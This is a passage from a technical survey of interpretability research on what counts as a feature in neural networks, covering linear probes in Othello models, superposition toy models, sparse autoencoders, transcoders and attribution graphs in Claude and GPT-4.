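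Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy. In their comparison, linear probes for black and white reached 75.0 percent and nonlinear ones 98.7 percent. The researchers could also change the model's representation of the board by adding a multiple of one probe direction to the residual stream at each layer. The model then averaged 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one, compared with about 2.7 without the change.

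The interventions alone don't favour directions, because the nonlinear method changed the model's moves almost as reliably. The better argument is that the linear account is simpler. It replaces a trained network and repeated adjustments with the addition of a vector, which makes it less likely that the probe computes something that the model doesn't. The linear account also made a correct prediction that the first probes had seemed to refute. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, also found directions for the board in Othello models, and changing them at certain layers altered the predicted moves.

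But the researchers saved the hypothesis by changing the labels, and it's unclear how many such changes to allow before rejecting it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that represents the square of a distance, which is nonlinear in distance but may be linear in the quantity needed to calculate gravity. The directions also don't explain everything the model does. Late in the game, it often identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the whole board, so it probably also has simpler ways to find moves.

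Othello is also a much simpler domain than language, with a known correct answer for every square. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a "truth direction" that Marks and Tegmark found in language models in 2023. The direction separates true statements from false ones across a range of topics, but a probe alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

### What it means for a concept to have a direction

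A direction can be used to read a feature with a probe or to change the model's behaviour by adding a vector. In 2023 Kiho Park and colleagues defined these two uses separately and worked out how they are related. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates their definitions, which apply to a language model's last step. In that step, the probability of token $y$ after text $x$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)}$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the model's final vector for the text and $\gamma(y)$ is a fixed vector for the token.

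The concept "male to female" corresponds to word pairs such as "king" and "queen". It has a direction among the token vectors if the difference for every pair, such as $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, is a positive multiple of the same vector $\bar{\gamma}$. It has a direction $\bar{\lambda}$ among the text vectors if a step along $\bar{\lambda}$ makes the female word more likely without affecting concepts that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in English or French.

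The two directions needn't be the same, and ordinary geometry can't connect them. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the model's predictions stay the same if one replaces every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$:

$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma) = \lambda^\top A^{-1} A\,\gamma = \lambda^\top\gamma$$

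The rotation argument also applies to transformations that stretch and skew the space. The token vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. Mapping $(a, b)$ to $(a - b, b)$ turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, without changing the model's behaviour. The angle between two concept directions therefore can't be determined from behaviour without something else to fix the geometry.

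Park and colleagues fixed it by requiring concepts that can vary independently to be at right angles. They called a measure with this property a causal inner product. One example, which depends on an assumption about how concepts vary across the vocabulary, is

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ records how the elements of the token vectors vary together across the whole vocabulary. Transforming all the token vectors by $A$ changes the covariance in a way that exactly cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The measure also converts one kind of direction into the other, since $\bar{\lambda}$ is a multiple of $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar{\gamma}$. One can therefore use word pairs to calculate a direction for changing the model's output.

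These definitions make "this concept has a direction" a precise statement, but they cover only concepts that show up in contrasts between words. They also leave some choices open, including which representations count as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ on this choice. Angles are meaningful if only rotations leave a representation the same, but not if any invertible transformation does.

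### What researchers gave up

Neurons are given by the architecture, but researchers need a method to select directions, so the resulting units depend on how well that method works. Probes and word pairs require researchers to name the properties first. Even in Othello, where researchers could list the state of every square, they began with the wrong labels. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, so a method would have to find the directions and their meanings from the activations alone, assuming something about what distinguishes a feature's direction from all the others.

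## Three definitions of a feature and the hypothesis of superposition, 2022

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to define a feature satisfactorily and considered three definitions. They wrote with the third in mind but were not very attached to it, and they thought it important not to settle on a definition too early.

### Any function of the input

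The first definition counts any function of the input as a feature, so it excludes nothing, like the 2020 glossary entry. Elhage and colleagues objected that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. They also thought features were special because the same ones form reliably in different models.

If *c* is 1 when a photograph contains a cat and *d* is 1 when it contains a car, and each is otherwise 0, then *c* + *d* and *c* − *d* carry the same information as *c* and *d*. For a photograph of a cat without a car, only *c* is nonzero in the original pair, but *c* + *d* and *c* − *d* both equal 1. If few photographs contain both, "cat" and "car" therefore give the sparser description. A method that favors sparse descriptions can find them without labels, much as Olshausen and Field's method found stripes in natural images.

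The broad definition is still useful for some purposes. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats a feature's value as depending only on the text, so features can exist independently of any model. It studies how many dimensions a layer needs to represent a list of features and make them easy to read, and the answer should hold whatever is on the list. But this doesn't help identify which features a trained network uses.

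### A property that people can understand

Under the second definition, a feature is the presence in the input of a concept people can understand. All the examples that had led Elhage and colleagues to talk about features fit this definition. But they objected that it excludes properties a network may use that nobody understands yet. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, discovered an important chemical structure, people might not recognise it at first.

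Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, nevertheless took a feature to be a property of the input that most people would recognise. This suited their method, which fits probes to labelled text. But some of the neurons they found didn't match the labels. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, their search for verbs turned up a neuron that responds to most verbs but not to passive ones. Another neuron responds to every passive verb, but also to neighbouring prepositions. These neurons show that a network can divide the input differently from a list of familiar concepts. They don't show that networks use incomprehensible features, because both follow grammatical patterns that one can describe with some effort.

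### A neuron in a larger network

Under the third definition, a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. Curves qualify because researchers find curve detectors in many vision models above some minimum size. Researchers have seen some other properties only in polysemantic neurons, and the hope is that a larger network would dedicate a neuron to each of them.

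Elhage and colleagues admitted that this definition is slightly circular. We can't tell whether a neuron in the larger network represents one property or two without already knowing what counts as one property.

The size that counts as sufficient can also differ between properties. Suppose every network with *n* neurons dedicates half of them to the *n*/2 most important properties and represents the next 10*n* properties as mixtures over the other half. Each property then gets its own neuron in a large enough network, but about 95 percent of the properties represented in any network are in mixtures. Elhage and colleagues likewise thought that arbitrarily large models could still have a large fraction of their features in superposition. They conceded that the definition doesn't help with features that researchers have seen only in superposition, which they considered the much more common case.

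The definition keeps the neuron as the ideal unit, but that neuron belongs to a hypothetical larger network. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a given direction is a feature by examining only the network they have. Training a larger network and finding a neuron for the property the direction represents would be evidence that it is, but finding none would prove little, because the larger network might still be too small.

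A network with plenty of neurons might also fail to dedicate them to individual features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a study by Lecomte and colleagues in which the network had room to give every feature its own direction. Random starting weights could still put several features on the same neuron, and training could keep them there. In a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported giving toy networks enough neurons to avoid polysemanticity entirely, and developing a method of initialising and training the networks to make the neurons monosemantic. Whether a "sufficiently large" network dedicates neurons to features therefore depends on its training as well as its size.

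Another difficulty is that larger networks may divide features further. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They tested for more than 100 properties, using probes limited to between one and 256 neurons. A probe should need only one neuron to detect a property that has its own. As the models grew, some properties, including facts about people, gained a neuron that predicted them well, while others, such as parts of speech, changed little. For some of the simplest properties of text, probes seemed to need the fewest neurons in the smallest models.

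Gurnee and colleagues suggested an explanation for the last result. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. If so, the status of "capitals" depends on how one reads the definition:

- If a feature must have a neuron in every network above some size, "capitals" isn't a feature. "Abbreviations" isn't one either if it splits in turn.
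- If a neuron at one size is enough, "capitals" and "abbreviations" are both features, so the list includes a whole along with its parts.

The definition gives a fixed list of indivisible features only if the splitting eventually stops, and nothing in the definition guarantees that it will. Researchers later ran into the same problem when they enlarged learned dictionaries, and called it feature splitting.

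*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review that calls the notion of a feature "central yet elusive", defines features without the imagined network, as the units of a representation that can't be disentangled into simpler, distinct factors. This settles the case of "capitals", because anything that can be split this way is not a feature. But it is hard to show that a unit can't be split, since researchers can usually report only that it hasn't split so far.

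### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues looked to a larger network because of superposition, their hypothesis that a network with more features than neurons behaves like a noisy copy of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. A language model, for example, might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing, and there are probably more such people than neurons in the model. Olah and colleagues had suggested superposition in 2020 to explain how InceptionV1 spreads its car signal over dog neurons.

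A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would exploit this by asking a small network to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

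Here $h$ is the compressed vector, $x'$ is the rebuilt list and $b$ is a list of constants. Column $W_i$ of the table $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on how rare the features are. When they are always active, the network represents the two most important features as perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, the network keeps four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it keeps all five, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

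Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by about −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the readings along the five directions are

$$(1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31)$$

ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero. Adding a negative constant can remove the two readings of 0.31, but it also shrinks the correct one. The network partly compensates by lengthening its directions.

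Two features active at once can cause errors that no adjustment removes. If the first and third features both have a value of 1, their directions add up to the same point as the second feature alone with a value of 0.62, so nothing that reads the layer can distinguish the two cases.

Sparsity makes this tolerable because such collisions are rare. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, two or more are active on only about 2 percent of inputs, compared with 81 percent if each is active half the time. Making rare features half as common roughly halves the benefit of representing an extra one but cuts the number of collisions to about a quarter. Below some frequency, the benefit of the extra features outweighs the errors.

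Without the ReLU, even a single active feature produces false readings for its neighbours, and the network never keeps more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works out the case of two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. The best linear readout explains only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are, while a readout with ReLU explains nearly all of it once they are rare enough. A linear probe used to search for features can therefore do badly on one that the layer does represent.

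The pentagon's layer has no privileged basis, so it has no neurons in the strict sense. In another experiment, a layer of 40 ReLU neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was active 30 percent of the time or more, every neuron served a single feature. When each was active 0.1 percent of the time, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. At frequencies in between, the layer had both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, and the most important features tended to have their own neurons. So whether neurons are good units can depend on how often features occur as well as on the architecture.

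### Four properties of a representation

Elhage and colleagues arranged their assumptions as four properties, each stricter than the one before:

1. Decomposability: one can describe the activations in terms of features whose meaning doesn't depend on the values of the other features.
2. Linearity: each feature has a direction, and the layer represents several features at once by adding their directions, each scaled by its feature's value.
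3. Absence of superposition: the table of overlaps between directions, $W^\top W$, is invertible, which requires that there be no more features than dimensions.
4. Alignment with the axes: each feature lies along a single neuron. If each feature uses only a few neurons, the alignment is partial.

They expected the first two properties to hold widely and the last two only sometimes. On this view, directions are the general case, and neurons are good units only in layers that have all four properties. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 come close to having all four. The pentagon is linear, but only two of the five rows in its table of overlaps are independent, so the table isn't invertible.

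Superposition also weakens the first property, which Elhage and colleagues considered the most important. In the pentagon, a reading along the second direction indicates the second feature only if the first and third aren't both active. Because such collisions are rare, the features can be understood separately on most inputs, but not all.

### Features given in advance

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues had to invent some. They described the list $x$ as the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. In doing so they assumed the third definition, so their experiments can't test it. They also assumed that features are rare, differ in importance and outnumber the available dimensions, conditions that favour superposition.

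Several outside researchers reproduced the main results, so there is little doubt that training can produce superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) rightly concludes only that it occurs "in at least some situations". But experiments that start with a list of features can't show what the features of a trained language model are.

Even in the toy networks, the features that researchers supply can differ from the ones the network represents. When two features always occur together and there is room for only one, the network represents their sum and drops their difference. If cats and cars always appeared together, the network would represent "cat plus car" as a single unit, although Elhage and colleagues had given it as an example of a mixture.

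"Toy Models of Superposition" supports the claim that real networks use superposition mainly by arguing that it fits what researchers had already observed. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are probably rarer. But polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. If two features each align with one of two neurons and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions.

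Gurnee and colleagues offered more direct evidence from a model with a billion parameters. Three neurons in one layer respond to the phrase "social security", and each also responds to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. This is good evidence that a combination of neurons can represent a phrase better than any one of those neurons can. It doesn't establish that the layer has more features than dimensions, which would require counting the features.

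In 2026 Barez and colleagues still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and other researchers have argued against it even in InceptionV1.

If the hypothesis is right, a method that looks for sparse combinations of many directions might recover the features. In another comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported trying this with a sparse autoencoder. On artificial data, it learned features almost identical to the ones they had put in. On activations from a small language model, where they didn't know the true features, their first results were inconclusive.

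## Sparse autoencoder latents as the new units, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's interpretability team had an alternative to sparse autoencoders. If superposition hides a network's features, researchers could train networks without superposition, in the hope that every feature would get its own neuron. The team expected such networks to perform worse but thought they would be valuable for research. It had given up on this approach by October 2023, when it published "Towards Monosemanticity".

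### Why training did not produce clean neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, which needs several active neurons to tell features apart, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

They explained this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The text is always in one of four equally common situations, A, B, C or D, and a different token follows each. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *p* when the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two. The average losses are

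$$\text{A only: } \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{A and B: } \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic, because representing many features ambiguously generally gives a lower loss than representing a few clearly. Training therefore tends to favour a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one.

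The result depends on the loss function. Under squared error, an even guess among three tokens has a loss of 2/3, and an even guess between two has a loss of 1/2. The average losses are then equal, at 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 and 1/2. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so the pressure that mixes meanings in a language model's neurons does not necessarily mix them in a dictionary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

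A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ from a network that has already finished training and approximates it as a sum of directions:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, with length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is the latent's activation. The weights $w_i$ and the constant $c_i$ determine when the latent is active, and $b$ is a constant vector. The part that computes the activations is the encoder, and the part that adds up the directions is the decoder. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

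$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the error in rebuilding the vector. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Olshausen and Field had minimised nearly the same quantity for patches of images, but they searched for the best amounts for each patch, whereas the encoder computes them in one step.

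For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, at 120 degrees to one another. Any two of them overlap by cos 120° = −0.5. Suppose also that the encoder reads along the same three directions and all constants are zero. If $x$ is $2d_2$, the readings are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns them into 0, 2 and 0, and the decoder returns $2d_2$. If $x$ is $2d_1 + 2d_2$, the readings are 1, 1 and −2. The first two are 1 instead of 2 because each active direction subtracts 1 from the other's reading. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, and the decoder returns $d_1 + d_2$, which has the same direction as $x$ but half its length.

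The directions are fine, since activations of 2 and 2 would rebuild the vector perfectly. The encoder is too simple to find these activations, and no choice of weights and constants would let it handle all three directions correctly both alone and in pairs. A slower search could solve such cases. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder partly because it can process billions of vectors and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An MLP layer also computes weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinear function, so its abilities are similar to the encoder's.

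### Latents against neurons in small models

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They collected 8 billion activation vectors and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, focusing on one with 4,096.

One of the dictionary's latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens where the latent is active, and 98 percent of those where it is strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The dictionary's training used no information about the layer's effect on predictions, so this is independent evidence that the network uses the latent's direction.

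Inspecting individual neurons would not have revealed this latent. Its direction has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

Arabic script is an easy case because a computer can recognise it by its characters. To rate more typical latents, one of the researchers scored examples without knowing whether they came from a latent or a neuron. The examples spanned the whole range of activation, whereas the team's earlier ratings of neurons had relied on the strongest activations. He considered a latent or neuron quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. But he was the only rater, he belonged to the team, and he scored just 162 latents and neurons. The ratings also left out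 the 11 percent of latents that were never or almost never active.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file", and the others were hard to interpret. A single-token latent is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything, and a latent for a broader context is stronger evidence.

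They then trained a second transformer from a different random start and fitted a separate dictionary to it. The typical latent in the first dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with the most similar latent in the second. The corresponding figure for the two models' neurons was 0.46. By this measure, latents recur across networks more consistently than neurons do, although the two networks had the same architecture and training text.

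Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, independently applied the method to the residual streams of two models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had GPT-4 describe each latent from examples and then use the description to predict the latent's activations on new text. Each latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. In early layers, latents scored well above the stream's own axes, random directions and the directions found by older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. Cunningham and colleagues noted that latents in later layers may be harder to describe from their inputs because they are often best explained by their effect on the output.

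Even in an early layer, the descriptions were often poor. The first five latents in one arbitrarily ordered dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

A test of what the network uses gave clearer results. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations of some latents with their activations on a version of the sentence about Vanessa, and measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for that version. They had to replace fewer latents than principal components to get equally close. But with the sparsest dictionaries, the predictions never came as close as with the others, however many latents they replaced, because those dictionaries reconstructed the stream less accurately.

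### Millions of latents in Claude and GPT-4

It was unclear whether the method would work on models that people actually use. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* described dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, trained on the residual stream at the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the stream.

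Many of these latents stood for something more abstract than a word or a script. One in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including sentences about it in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and pictures of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code. It was active when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in any of three programming languages, and when a program divided by zero, but not when the same misspelling appeared in English prose.

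To test whether such latents affect behaviour, the team held the latents' activations at artificial values, a technique called steering. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. When the team raised the code-error latent while Claude read a correct program, Claude produced a false error message. When they lowered it on a faulty program, Claude gave the output the program would have produced without the fault. These specific, opposite effects are much stronger evidence for the code-error label than a general change in output would be. However, the values were several times larger than any that occur naturally, so the experiments are weaker evidence of what the latents do at ordinary strength.

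Most latents did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample from the 1-million-latent dictionary, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Random latents also received higher automated ratings for interpretability than random neurons. But the team had no good way to measure whether a latent is active every time its concept appears, and weak activations matched the labels less well than strong ones.

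Larger dictionaries also tended to have more unused latents. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they were active on none of 10 million tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reduced this to 7 percent in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. They started the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and also trained dead latents to model the remaining error.

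Gao and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty, which makes activations too small. If the right value for an activation $f$ is 2, training minimises $(2 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.4$, the activation is 1.8. They instead kept only the *k* largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active latents without shrinking their activations.

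How well a dictionary scores depends heavily on the measure. One common measure compares the damage from replacing activations with rebuilt ones to the damage from setting them to zero. By this measure, Bricken and colleagues' 4,096 latents preserved 79 percent of their MLP layer's contribution to prediction, and 131,072 latents preserved 94.5 percent. Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4's residual stream scored 98.2 percent. But setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that almost any replacement scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated that GPT-4, when run with the rebuilt activations, predicts text as well as a model trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power.

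Larger dictionaries reduced the error, but Gao and colleagues could fit the trend better by assuming that, with a fixed number of active latents, some error would remain at any dictionary size. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise. They also conceded that many of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

### Feature splitting

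Enlarging a dictionary also changes which units it contains. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, in their dictionary of 512 latents. They found three in the dictionary of 4,096 and many more in the dictionary of 16,384, and called this feature splitting.

The researchers had not set out to look for distinctions among base64 strings, and at first they couldn't see why the middle dictionary had three latents for them. One latent responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. This difference is useful for prediction because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. The third latent responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which the researchers noticed because it was especially active on a token that stands for six spaces.

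Other splits also matched differences in what the model predicts. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In a larger dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning texts did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". So the narrower latents don't divide the broad one arbitrarily. But they didn't form a neat tree, because latents sometimes merged when the dictionary grew.

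Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an ideal set of "true features". If so, smaller dictionaries would give useful summaries, in which one latent covers a cluster of similar features, and the exact size would matter less.

A lower training loss is not by itself evidence of better units, because the loss favours compounds like the "blue square" latent when the dictionary has room for them. Suppose a vector is the sum of two perpendicular directions, each with an activation of 1. Two latents rebuild it at a sparsity penalty of 2λ. One latent that points along the sum needs an activation of only √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Gao and colleagues described the extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary rebuilds every vector perfectly with one active latent but has no interesting structure.

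### From latents to circuits

A list of latents doesn't show how a network computes with them. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain why this computation is hard to trace through MLP layers. A latent is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Suppose a latent in an earlier layer adds 1 to the input of a ReLU neuron. The neuron's activation rises from 3 to 4 if its other inputs sum to 3, but stays at 0 if they sum to −2. The effect of one latent on another through an MLP layer therefore depends on everything else in the input.

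Their solution was to approximate what the layer does instead of what it represents. A transcoder reads the input $h$ of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

$$\text{MLP}(h) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder and also has sparse latents, but it replaces the layer's neurons altogether. If latent $i$ writes the direction $d_i$ into the residual stream and a latent in a later layer reads the stream with weights $w_j$, the direct connection between them is $w_j \cdot d_i$. This number is the same for every input, and only the activation of latent $i$, which multiplies it, varies. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

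Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a whole model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions they write into layer $\ell$. In ordinary transcoders, a chain of nearly identical latents may carry "Copenhagen" through seven layers. A single cross-layer latent can replace the whole chain, which makes the circuit much shorter.

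To explain the model's answer to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the possible next tokens and "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They fix where each attention head attends and the divisors used in normalization at their values in the original model. The effect of one latent on another is then the first latent's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. For example, a latent with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the other latent's input. The contributions from all sources add up to the total input.

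Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million latents to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph showed "Dallas" latents exciting "Texas" latents, which together with "capital" latents led to "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" latents in the original model and activated "California" latents, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not predict that answer.

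Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have since published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia.

### How much the graphs left unexplained

The graph for Dallas is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts it revealed only a small part of what the model was doing.

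One reason is that the transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP outputs very accurately. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the MLP layers of a smaller, 18-layer model. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which they had limited to cases that the original got right without being very confident. In one example graph for the smaller model, they could trace 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens. The rest came from error nodes, which have no explanation. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

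The graphs also took the attention patterns as given. When the model picked "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter from the right option, but not how it had identified that option as right. Anthropic's team later added a way to trace why a head attends to a particular token.

A more basic problem is that a transcoder can produce the right output through the wrong steps. When the researchers changed a latent in the original model, the transcoder predicted the effects fairly well one layer later but much less accurately after many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates one cause in a toy model whose true circuit is known. If A activates B and B activates C, a cross-layer latent for A can write the contributions to both B and C, and the link from B to C disappears. Penalties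 for active latents can encourage this, because the shorter description needs fewer of them. The same ability that shortens the Copenhagen chain can therefore remove a real step. The Sacramento experiment guards against this error in one case, but each new graph needs its own test.

Feature splitting was a problem here too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders had even narrower latents. In practice, researchers group related latents by hand into "supernodes", such as "Texas" in the Dallas graph, so the units of the explanation are groups that a person chose for one prompt rather than the individual latents the method uses.

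### An entry in a learned dictionary

By 2025 "feature" usually meant an entry in a dictionary learned by a second network. Each entry is a direction together with the rule for when it is active. Gao and colleagues call such an entry a latent. Ameisen and colleagues prefer "feature" because they think it better describes the entries' role in a transcoder's computation. This definition is far more usable than one that treats a feature as a neuron in an imaginary larger network, because anyone with the dictionary can list its features, look up when each is active and change it, without naming any concept in advance.

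The definition of a latent depends on the second network, which learns the dictionary, as well as on the network under study. Cunningham and colleagues distinguished unknown "network features" from learned "dictionary features", and hoped that every network feature would have a close match in the dictionary. Later work often uses one word for both, which makes it easy to assume that the match has been established. The number of base64 latents depends on the dictionary size the researcher picks. The strength of the sparsity penalty affects how many latents are active, and whether the second network is trained to rebuild a layer's activations or predict its output affects what the latents are for. Under any of these settings, the latents only approximate the original network, whereas its neurons describe a layer exactly.

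Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are composed of features. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesised that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the basic units of an organism. But they added that cells are well defined, while their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy" and changes as the tools improve. The conjecture that an ideal set of true features exists is easier to test. If it is right, latents should eventually stop splitting as dictionaries grow, and dictionaries trained with different settings should converge on the same set.

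## Tests of whether latents are complete, atomic and unique, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested the conjecture that dictionaries approach an ideal set of true features. Working mostly with open models much smaller than Claude or GPT-4, they checked whether dictionaries leave anything out, whether latents break down into simpler ones, and whether a second training run produces the same latents.

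### Completeness

A latent found only in the larger of two dictionaries may be a narrower version of one in the smaller dictionary, or it may represent something the smaller dictionary missed. Leask and colleagues distinguished these cases by moving latents between dictionaries, which they call stitching. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They compared the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

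Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest with a similarity above 0.7. Adding these "novel" latents to the smallest dictionary cut its reconstruction error by almost 10 percent. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure" and had a similarity of only about 0.3 to its nearest counterparts. Where this latent was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger dictionary's error.

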